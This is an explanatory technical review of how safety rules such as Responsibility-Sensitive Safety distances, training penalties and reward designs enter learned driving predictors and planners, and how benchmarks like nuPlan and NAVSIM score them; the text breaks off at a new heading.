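# Safety rules inside learned driving models, and safety checks on their output

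## Learned driving models and the places a safety rule can enter

Many times a second, an automated car's software forecasts where other road users are going and picks a path for the car. Engineers once wrote both parts by hand. Neural networks took over the forecasting first and the path-picking later. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) described nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving with a simulator, and reported that learned planners had not yet overtaken hand-written ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a working robotaxi service in which a generative network produces the car's trajectories.

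A learned driving model is trained mostly on recordings of people driving. It can reproduce them closely and still propose a dangerous trajectory, because the usual training does not explicitly penalize danger. Engineers can build safety rules into the model, or leave it unchanged and check each trajectory before the car follows it. Many systems do some of both.

### Predictors and planners

A trajectory is a sequence of future positions and speeds at fixed time steps. A predictor is a learned model that forecasts the trajectories of other road users from their recent movement, the road layout and the traffic signals. A planner chooses the trajectory of the automated car, called the ego vehicle. Manas and Paschke (2025) make the same distinction in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, and add that a plan must be safe, legal and comfortable, while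 a forecast only has to be accurate. A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

One network can both forecast the motion of other road users and plan the car's own path. In the Waymo technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of networks that take in five seconds of history and generate the next eleven seconds of motion for eight road users together, including the ego vehicle. They turned these networks into planners by training them a little further, with the intended route as an extra input and only the ego vehicle's path as output. Waymo's deployed system also uses a single decoder to forecast other road users' motion and generate trajectories for the car.

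This double role makes the word "rule" ambiguous, and it always matters whether a rule binds the car or describes other drivers. For example, "keep a safe distance from the car in front" is an instruction for the ego vehicle, and a planner that breaks it has made a mistake. When the same rule is applied to a van in the next lane, it is a guess about how the van's driver will behave, and the guess is sometimes bad because people tailgate. A predictor that assumes every driver keeps a proper gap will be wrong about the tailgaters, who are the most important drivers to predict correctly.

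Training for most of these networks starts with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Engineers show the network a recorded scene, let it produce a continuation, and adjust it to make what the driver did more likely. Baniodeh and colleagues did this with about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. If the recorded driver followed the car ahead at 45 m, training treats 45 m as correct, whether the cars were travelling at 20 km/h or 120 km/h.

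### Why a small error is not safe driving

The usual score for such a model is displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the recorded positions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the two standard forms, the average and the final displacement error:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert$$

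Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the recorded one, and $T$ is the number of steps. Some papers report a root mean square error (RMSE) instead, which gives large misses more weight. Many let the predictor make several guesses and score only the closest, so the other guesses don't affect the score.

These numbers normally come from open-loop tests, which compare a model's output with a recording but don't use the output to steer a car. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a simulated or real car, so the car ends up somewhere slightly different from the recording and the model has to continue from there. nuPlan offers two kinds of closed-loop test. In one, the other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. In the other, a simple car-following formula drives the other vehicles, so they brake when the ego vehicle gets in their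 way, but pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners very differently. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a small network that received only the ego vehicle's own recent motion and the centreline of its route. Although it had no information about other road users, it scored 86 out of 100 in nuPlan's open-loop test, the best of all the planners they compared. It scored 54 in the closed loop with reactive traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 38 in the open loop and 77 in the closed loop. A high ranking by displacement error is therefore weak evidence that a planner can drive among other cars.

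In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven newer planners and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score. With only seven planners, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. Wang and colleagues also tested an open-loop score based on rules (no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort). Across eight planners, its rank correlation with closed-loop performance was 0.90. The problem therefore seems to come more from measuring distance to a recording than from open-loop testing itself. One exception was SafeDrive, which was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions in the open loop but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and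 colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly.

Displacement error does not account for the direction of a deviation, so a plan one metre left of the recorded path gets the same score as a plan one metre right of it, even if only one of them clips a parked van. It also treats each position separately, so a path can stay close to the recording while jerking about in a way no car could follow.

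Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, measured how much the jerking matters. They tested a learned planner called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a simulator rebuilt from real camera recordings. Plans from drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 m) than plans from drives that finished (2.0 m), but these were different drives and the scenes may not have been equally hard. A paired test gave a cleaner comparison. When they smoothed the middle of each plan and left its endpoint alone, the average displacement error changed by about three centimetres, while the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. The faults were in the middle of the plans. The share of planned positions that overlapped another road user rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 8.2 per cent at 2.5 seconds,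 then fell to 3.5 per cent at the end, the only point that final displacement error measures.

Learned driving models also face distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets. The nuPlan recordings leave out heavy rain and night driving, so a planner trained on them alone has no examples of either to learn from. A model's own errors can also cause the shift. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line that human drivers take, and because the recordings contain few examples of what to do from there, the next error tends to be larger. Dauner and colleagues show that their small network starts extrapolating its own mistakes half a second into a simulated drive, and the car eventually leaves the road. An open-loop test cannot reveal this drift because it puts the car back on the human path at every step.

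Some evidence does link open-loop error to closed-loop failures. Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design of their network fixed and increased the computing power used in training, and both fell together. They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in too many ways at once. That is a fair point, and it may be the one that matters to a company improving a single model. Their definition of failure makes the result a bit less surprising, though. A simulated drive failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had. Two of these three criteria measure resemblance to a human driver, as displacement error does. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) concedes that simple error measures are often good enough where road users interact little, as on motorways.

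### Physical limits and conduct rules

Some of the rules engineers want to add are physical limits, which no vehicle can break. For example, a car cannot turn more tightly than its steering and tyres permit, or brake harder than its grip on the road allows. Others are conduct rules, such as keeping a following distance or stopping at a red light, which drivers can and do break.

A forecast or plan that breaks a physical limit can be discarded without loss, because it cannot happen. Conduct rules are harder to handle, because an output that breaks one may still be right. A forecast that someone will run a red light may be correct, and a plan that crosses a lane line may be the right plan. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the company's plain-language account of its safety rules, requires a car to veer into the next lane if that would avoid a crash without causing another. NAVSIM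 v2, the benchmark that supplies the open-loop rules Wang and colleagues discuss, waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording also broke it.

Engineers do not always keep the categories separate. HUGSIM's motion limits cap braking at 4.05 m/s², and Zhang and colleagues count any plan that exceeds this as a violation. A car may brake about twice as hard in an emergency. This cap describes smooth driving, and a network that could never exceed it could not make an emergency stop.

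### A safe distance in numbers

The best-known conduct rule in mathematical form comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for the response required when a car violates them. For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car is

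$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The symbols are:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$, the response time, during which the rear car has not yet begun to brake;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
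- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking the formula assumes of the front car;
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$, which replaces a negative result with zero.

The formula covers a case where the front car brakes hard to a stop, while the rear car keeps speeding up during the response time and then brakes to a stop. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the actual gap is smaller than the difference, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that follows this rule will not hit the front car, as long as the assumptions about the front car hold.

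In this example, both cars start at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at the maximum of 3 m/s² during its 1 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 m during the response time, including 1.5 m from the acceleration. It is then moving at 23 m/s and needs another 66.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m.

$$d_{\min}=20+1.5+\frac{23^2}{2\cdot 4}-\frac{20^2}{2\cdot 8}\approx 62.6\ \text{m}$$

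If we instead assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls from 66.1 m to 44.1 m and the safe gap falls to about 40.6 m. A real gap of 45 m is unsafe under the first setting but safe under the second. It also passes the two-second rule taught to new drivers, which gives 40 m at this speed.

The other parameters matter just as much. With rear-car braking still at 4 m/s², halving the response time cuts the safe gap to about 43.2 m, so 45 m is safe again. The safe distance therefore depends partly on the car's computers. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, study cars that send their planning to a remote server over a wireless link, whose delay lengthens the safe distance. When the gap becomes too short for the slower remote response, their system readies the car's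 own planner but keeps using the server. It returns the planning to the car once the gap is also too short for the local response time plus the time the switch takes. If the formula assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the 25 m credit disappears and the safe gap grows to 87.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such caution would choke traffic, and they want regulators to set the parameter values.

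The whole 62.6 m gap is an allowance for delay and for gentler braking. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating hard test scenes, calculates the distance at which braking alone can no longer prevent a crash. It assumes that both cars brake as hard as they can and that the rear car reacts instantly. Under those assumptions, if both cars here can brake at 8 m/s², each stops in 25 m and the required gap is zero. The 62.6 m is a conduct rule written with the equations of motion, which is probably why people so easily mistake it for a physical limit.

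### Four places for the same rule

If the setting is 4 m/s², the ego vehicle, following at 45 m, is 17.6 m too close. An engineer can use that fact in four places.

A safety rule can enter the model as an input. The engineer computes the 62.6 m and gives it to the network as another number alongside the positions and speeds. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a predictor. The model learns to use the number in whatever way lowers its training error, and may ignore it.

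It can be a penalty in training. The engineer adds to the training error a charge for every metre by which the planned gap falls short. A toy version shows what happens. Let the imitation error be the squared difference between the planned gap $g$ and the 45 m that the human driver kept, and let each missing metre cost $\lambda$:

$$(g-45)^2+\lambda\,\max(0,\;62.6-g)$$

With $\lambda=10$, the gap with the lowest total loss is 50 m, which is neither the human's gap nor the one the rule requires. The model learns to keep the full distance only when $\lambda$ reaches about 35. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can include a similar penalty in the reward, and Waymo trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties. The model can still break the rule wherever the penalty is smaller than the loss from departing from the rest of its training,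 and the penalty no longer applies once training ends.

The rule can be a layer that alters the network's output. If the network plans to keep a 45 m gap, the layer might lower the planned speeds until the gap grows to 62.6 m. The network can still produce any raw plan, but the layer outputs only the corrected one. The smoothing step of Zhang and colleagues alters every plan in this way, although it is added only after the network has been trained. It takes about 21 milliseconds, and it cut the share of VaVAM's planned positions that broke a motion limit from 44 per cent to zero. A layer corrects only what its designer wrote it to correct, and this one doesn't take other vehicles into account, so it would leave the 45 m gap unchanged.

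The safety rule can also be a test applied after planning. A separate program compares the gap in the finished plan with 62.6 m and rejects the plan if the gap is shorter. The car then follows a fallback trajectory, such as steady braking at 4 m/s² until the gap is long enough. The model can output any plan, and the car either follows it unchanged or discards it. Dauner and colleagues use a simple test of this type in their rule-based planner, which replaces the best available trajectory with an emergency stop if that trajectory leads to a collision within two seconds.

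With rear-car braking set to 6 m/s², the network receives 40.6 instead of 62.6, the penalty is zero, the layer has nothing to correct and the test passes. In this scene, the braking value matters more than which of the four places the rule enters.

A system can apply safety rules in more than one place. Waymo uses rewards and penalties in training, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories its network generates. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as an AI-based safety system. A check on a model's output can therefore be another learned model, with its own errors, rather than a comparison of two numbers such as 45 and 62.6.

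## The case for giving the model safe distances as inputs

Drivers react to gaps. They brake or change lane when they come up too fast behind a lorry, and speed up when the road ahead is clear. A network given only positions and speeds has to learn from examples which gaps are short at which speeds. Adding the safe distance as an input gives the network that information directly.

Liao and colleagues, who built the SafeCast predictor, make the fullest version of this argument. They say a model given safety margins as inputs learns how drivers respond to them, and so forecasts better in dense traffic and edge cases. They add that its forecasts are "inherently safety-compliant", so it doesn't have to rely on rules applied after the prediction.

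One advantage of adding a rule to a predictor as an input, rather than by a stricter method, is that the forecast doesn't have to obey it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers in Waymo's public motion recordings kept a safety-distance rule, using about 14.3 million data points. More than half kept it strictly, and the others fell short of it, mostly by a little. A predictor that receives the distance as a number can learn how far short of it people tend to fall, and when they back off.

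### From safe distances to a forecast

SafeCast takes three seconds of movement for a target vehicle and its neighbours, and usually forecasts the target's next five seconds. At each time step it computes RSS distances for every vehicle, using the following-distance formula for cars in the same lane and a sideways version for cars in adjacent lanes. The sideways version covers drift during the response time and the sideways braking afterwards, and adds a fixed margin for the small wobbles of normal driving.

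The program then builds a safety graph in which each node represents a vehicle and links join nearby vehicles. Each node holds the vehicle's position and the largest safe distances computed for it, lengthwise and sideways. Liao and colleagues use a second graph, which holds positions, speeds, accelerations and vehicle types, to infer what drivers intend to do.

A graph attention network processes both graphs. It updates each vehicle's numbers with a weighted mix of its neighbours' numbers, where the weight that vehicle $i$ gives to neighbour $j$ is

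$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\gamma_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp(\gamma_{ik})},\qquad \gamma_{ij}=\phi\!\left(\mathbf a^{\top}[\,h_i \,\|\, h_j\,]\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two vehicles' numbers after a learned transformation, $\|$ joins the two lists end to end, $\mathbf a$ is a learned vector, $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $N_i$ is the set of neighbours. Training sets $\mathbf a$ and the transformation, and so determines how much a safe distance counts. Liao and colleagues also add random noise of a learned size to the node values to imitate unpredictable real traffic.

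A separate temporal encoder follows the target vehicle's own history together with its safe distances. An attention layer merges the result with the features from the two graphs. The decoder then combines three sideways manoeuvres (straight on, left, right) with three changes of speed (faster, slower, constant), and gives each combination a probability and a spread of likely positions:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{m}P(m\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,m)$$

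$X$ is the observed history, $Y$ the future path and $m$ a manoeuvre.

Liao and colleagues fix the RSS response time at 0.8 s for motorways, but they infer the acceleration and braking limits from how the vehicles in the recordings have been moving. They argue that static limits would ignore weather, vehicle type and driving style, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that "fixed settings" reduce overfitting. The safety graph links two vehicles only if they are closer than a threshold given as 2 m. Motorway lanes are wider than that, so taken literally, the threshold would leave almost every vehicle without a neighbour. The figure may be a misprint.

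### How much the distances improve accuracy

SafeCast forecast more accurately than earlier models on four datasets. On NGSIM, a collection of American motorway recordings, its RMSE at five seconds was 2.89 m, against 3.40 m for the best earlier model in the comparison. On HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, it was 0.79 m against 1.01 m, and on MoCAD, from the streets of Macao, 2.99 m against 3.32 m. The improvement was smaller on ApolloScape, an urban collection with pedestrians and cyclists, where the weighted average error fell by 2.5 per cent. The gains come mostly at longer range. One second ahead on NGSIM, SafeCast had an error of 0.40 m, against 0.23 m for an earlier model called BAT.

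The safe distances explain only a small part of this lead. Liao and colleagues removed components one at a time and retrained the model on NGSIM. Without the safety-aware spatial encoder, which processes the safety graph, the five-second error rose from 2.89 m to 3.02 m, still lower than that of every earlier model in the comparison. The error rose to 2.96 m without the temporal encoder and to 3.70 m without the decoder's division into manoeuvres.

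Neither of the two safety figures isolates the effect of the RSS distances. Removing the spatial encoder also removes layers that process positions, and it leaves the safe distances in the temporal encoder. Liao and colleagues ran a version without RSS, but they show its output only in three pictures of NGSIM scenes. In all three, the full model's forecast lies closer to the recorded path, and in one, the version without RSS forecasts an unsafe lane change that never happened. Three chosen scenes can't establish an average effect. The ablation figures are each version's best result on the test set, with no spread reported over repeated runs, so a difference of 7 cm could be luck.

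One reason to expect a modest effect is that SafeCast calculates the safe distance from movements that the network already receives, so the input adds the formula but no new observations. With the formula supplied, a network with about 235,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards, doesn't have to learn that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A much larger network with far more data could probably learn that by itself.

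### Other predictors that take risk as an input

Several groups have tried a related input called a risk field, a number that rises as another vehicle gets closer or a collision gets nearer in time. *STRAP* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2025) computes the risk field for a set of possible destinations and merges it with the other features. *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (Han, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attaches nine values for the risk around each road user to that road user's recorded positions. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a risk input to MTR, a strong general-purpose predictor.

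| Predictor | Error measure | Part removed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCast (Liao and colleagues) | RMSE at 5 s | Safety-aware spatial encoder | 2.89 m | 3.02 m |
| STRAP (Ning and colleagues) | RMSE at 5 s | Risk-fusion module | 3.52 m | 3.56 m |
| LSTM with risk (Han and colleagues) | Average error over 6 s | Risk input | 1.12 m | 1.21 m |
| MTR with risk (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | Average error, best of six guesses, scenes without a collision | Risk input and its encoder | 0.84 m | 0.89 m |

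Every comparison shows a reduction, of between about 1 and 7 per cent, so such inputs probably help accuracy a little. The last two rows are the cleaner tests because little changes in them except the risk input.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict crashes, a more direct test of safety than displacement error. They put volunteers in a driving simulator, staged cut-ins, merges and sudden braking, and kept 1,879 events, of which 717 ended in a crash. They counted a collision miss when a crash occurred but none of the model's six forecasts contained one. Adding the risk input improved accuracy in the scenes without a crash, but the miss rate rose from 10.3 to 11.3 per cent. Although the rise is too small to show that the input does harm, it does show that lower displacement error need not mean better warning of collisions. The miss rate fell to 9.3 per cent after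 they also built a range of risk levels into the decoder and trained the network to predict the risk itself.

Public driving datasets leave out most hazardous scenes, and Wang, Xu and colleagues also argue that models trained on them treat other drivers as friendlier than they are. A forecast that always kept to the safe distance would make the same mistake, which is a reason to be wary of calling a forecast "safety-compliant".

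A poor risk estimate can also make the forecast worse. In *From Cues to Horizons*, Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk several seconds ahead, which requires predicting where every vehicle will be. When they assumed that all vehicles would hold their speed, the average error was 1.05 m, slightly worse than the 1.03 m without a risk input. The error fell to 0.96 m with learned predictions of the positions, and to 0.91 m with the true future positions, which would not be available in real use. A good risk input therefore depends on already having a fairly good forecast.

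### Why an accurate forecast may still be unsafe

Nothing in SafeCast requires a safe output. The decoder can predict any position, and Liao and colleagues train the model on two loss terms: the squared distance between the forecast and the recorded path, and the probability the model assigned to what happened. If a forecast puts two cars in the same place, these terms penalise it only for departing from the recording. If the recorded driver tailgated, a forecast of tailgating scores best, whatever the safe-distance input. This is correct behaviour for a predictor, but it contradicts the claim that the forecasts comply with safety rules by construction.

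Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that training a model to minimise average displacement makes it favour ordinary driving and smooth over rare conflicts. Their own network takes no risk input and learns to predict risk as an output.

A second difficulty is that the fitted parameters describe only what drivers did in the recording. In the earlier example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the safe gap is 62.6 m if the front car can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose a program is fitted to a recording of calm motorway traffic in which nobody brakes harder than 4 m/s², and it takes this as the front car's limit. The front car's assumed stopping distance doubles from 25 m to 50 m, and the safe gap falls to 37.6 m. A 45 m gap now counts as safe, but it is too short if the front car makes an emergency stop, which never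 happened in the recording.

Defenders can answer that RSS was always meant to reflect ordinary driving. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that engineers can adjust to a society's expectations, and notes that nobody drives as if the car in front could brake like a race car. That is a fair answer for a predictor, which has to anticipate real drivers. But it doesn't make an inferred limit a safety standard, because a regulator who sets a braking value decides how much risk to accept, and inferring the value from traffic leaves out that decision.

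Liao and colleagues report neither a collision rate nor a count of RSS violations. Work on simulated junctions shows why such counts matter. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) trained a multi-vehicle forecaster on trajectories of ideally behaved traffic. The forecaster reproduced the trajectories with low error but broke traffic rules when it drove vehicles in a simulator. In *Enactor* (2026), the original data for one junction contained no red-light violations and 32 events in which two vehicles came within a short time of colliding. An earlier learned model produced 169 violations and 378 such events. One version of the new model cut the violations to 5 but still produced 366 near-collision events. These tests are evidence against inferring compliance from accuracy, but they don't show whether safe-distance inputs help, because they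 don't compare models with and without them.

### Whether better forecasts make any planner safer

A more modest defence drops the claim of compliance and holds that a predictor only has to be accurate, because every planner that uses its forecasts will then drive better. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this by connecting several predictors to two planners in nuPlan, in 50 scenes where the ego vehicle had to interact closely with other road users. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other prepared separate responses to several possible futures and delayed choosing between them.

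The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. The simpler planner crashed in 12 per cent of scenes even when it received the true future movements of everyone else. The other planner crashed in 2 per cent with the same information, and in 2 to 8 per cent with learned predictions. Each 2 per cent is a single scene, so the collision rates are too coarse to distinguish between good predictors.

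Better forecasts helped the second planner up to a point. Its overall driving score was 0.75 with simple extrapolation, between 0.79 and 0.85 with learned predictors, and 0.88 with perfect forecasts. However, the most accurate learned predictor did not produce the best driving. Among the learned predictors, a cut-down version of MTR scored highest, despite having 86 per cent fewer parameters and a larger open-loop error than the full-sized model. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with this planner held up until the average forecast error in simulation reached about 1.3 m. By comparison, the 13 cm that SafeCast gains from its safety-aware spatial encoder looks too small to change how a car drives, although the comparison is loose because the error measures differ.

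Han and colleagues supplement the input with a separate program. After their risk-aware network makes its forecasts, the program computes the risk along each candidate path for the ego vehicle. It sets the speed for each whole path based on the riskiest stretch, then chooses the path that permits the highest speed. In road tests, the planned speed dropped slightly when a large truck was in the next lane.

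## The case for training the model against safety rules

A network that receives a safe distance as an input can ignore it, because ordinary training never penalizes a short gap. Engineers can penalize short gaps by adding the rule to the training error or to a reward.

The best argument for training a model against safety rules is that they can supply information missing from driving recordings. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving that contained no real collisions. A model that imitates such recordings learns where people drive, but little about which departures from their path would be harmless and which would be fatal. A rule can grade any trajectory, including one that no sensible driver would take.

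Training is also a convenient time to apply a rule. The grading program can use the recorded positions of everyone in the scene, including where they went next, while a program in a moving car has only its own sensors and forecasts. Grading happens only during training, so it uses none of the car's computing time on the road. However, unlike a built-in layer or an output check, it adds nothing to the finished system that can block a bad plan.

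### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

ChauffeurNet works on an overhead image of the scene. For each future step $k$ it predicts a map $B_k(x,y)$, the probability that the ego vehicle will cover each pixel. Two of its training losses measure how much of that map lies where the car should not be:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{onroad}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,\bigl(1-\text{Road}(x,y)\bigr)$$

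$W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height, $\text{Obj}_k$ is 1 on pixels that another road user occupies at step $k$, and $\text{Road}$ is 1 on road pixels. Because $B_k$ holds probabilities, moving the predicted car slightly away from a van lowers the loss slightly, which gives training a gradient to follow.

If the recordings contain only good driving, the model soon stops learning from these losses. It learns to predict positions near the recorded path, where there is nothing to hit, and both losses fall towards zero. Bansal and colleagues therefore created examples of bad driving. They shifted the middle of recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted smooth curves through the result. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road. Since the imitation loss would train the model to copy those crashes, they also switched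 imitation off for a random half of the training examples.

The planner was tested in 20 simulated scenes with a car parked at the roadside. When it was trained with the altered paths and the penalties but with the imitation loss at full strength, it hit the parked car about half the time, no better than with plain imitation. Randomly switching off the imitation loss during training stopped it from outweighing the penalties and cut the collision rate to 10 per cent, or two scenes.

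The main weakness of penalties is that they compete with everything else in the training error, as in the toy example with the 45 m gap. In ChauffeurNet, this competition had less predictable effects. The planner that was best at passing parked cars passed slow ones too readily, and at the two highest closing speeds it grazed the edge of the road. A version that only halved the weight on imitation handled the slow cars better and the parked cars worse.

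### Rules as rewards

A penalty on one predicted path doesn't show the model where its own driving leads. In reinforcement learning the model drives in a simulator, and the rule grades what happens. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of training in one objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

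Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $D$ is the set of recordings, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward $R$ is the sum of two terms:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\,0),\qquad R_{\text{off-road}}=\text{clip}(-1-e,\,-2,\,0)$$

Here, $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $e$ is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car that passes a van with 40 cm to spare receives a reward of −0.6, and one that leaves a metre or more is not penalised. Imitation guides the model where recordings are plentiful, and the reward has more influence where they are scarce.

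Lu and colleagues ranked scenes from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The figures below come from models they trained on the hardest tenth of those scenes. A failure means the car collided with something or left the road during a ten-second drive.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
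|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Rewards alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better imitation method, which supports the claim that rules help most where examples are rare. Across all scenes it did no better than that method, and it covered about a tenth less ground, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large rise in failures, but a large reward made the driving worse.

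They also sorted 40 failures of the combined model and 40 of the better imitation model by cause. The combined model had fewer sideways scrapes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But its reward contained no rule about lanes, and in 7 cases it strayed into another lane and crashed, which the imitation model never did.

*DriveMind* (2025) notes that when a collision penalty is the only reward, the best strategy is often to stand still. Many designers therefore add rewards for speed, position and heading, but each addition can create a loophole. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained planners on a popular reward of this kind, which rewards the car for keeping to a target speed. The target at a red light is zero, and lights in their simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some planners learned to sit through the green and collect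 more reward at the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the whole list with progress along the route:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that time step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it reduces the reward. A collision ends the drive and incurs a final penalty $T$. The car can earn reward for at most 100 per cent of the route, so it gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

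With this reward, their planner scored 91.3 in nuPlan against replayed traffic and 90.6 against reactive traffic, the best result for a learned planner in their comparison. On a harder set of routes in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, it scored 64, while a hand-written planner scored 73. The CARLA comparison slightly favors the hand-written planner, which was told in advance what type of hazard was on the route. Both planners received exact positions instead of sensor data, so these results leave out perception errors.

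### The PDM score

Since then, many developers have trained a planner by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's own score. The usual choice is the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced together with a benchmark of real camera recordings. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller then steers the car along it while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The score for one scene is

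$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The terms are:

- NC (no at-fault collision), which is 0 after a collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and otherwise 1;
- DAC (drivable area compliance), which is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1;
- EP (ego progress), the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner judges safely possible;
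- TTC (time to collision), which is 0 if the car, continuing at constant speed and heading, would come too close in time to a collision, and otherwise 1;
- C (comfort), which is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Take the earlier scene, with both cars at 20 m/s and a gap of 45 m where RSS requires 62.6 m. Suppose the car in front holds its speed and the rule-based planner would cover 80 m in four seconds. A plan that slows gently at 1 m/s² covers 72 m, so EP is 0.9. It restores the RSS distance after about 2.3 seconds, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows. If it passes the other tests, its score is

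$$1\times1\times\frac{5(0.9)+5(1)+2(1)}{12}\approx0.96$$

A plan that holds 20 m/s covers the full 80 m and scores 1.00, even though it stays too close to the car in front throughout. It passes the time-to-collision test because a car never reaches one ahead that is moving at the same speed. Training a planner to maximise this score therefore slightly rewards staying too close.

The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes, so putting a table's averaged subscores back into the formula gives a different number, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns. On the benchmark's test scenes, the recorded human drivers average 94.8 out of 100. The best of the first learned planners that *NAVSIM* tested scored 84.0, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for the planner DrivoR.

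### Learning to predict the rule scores

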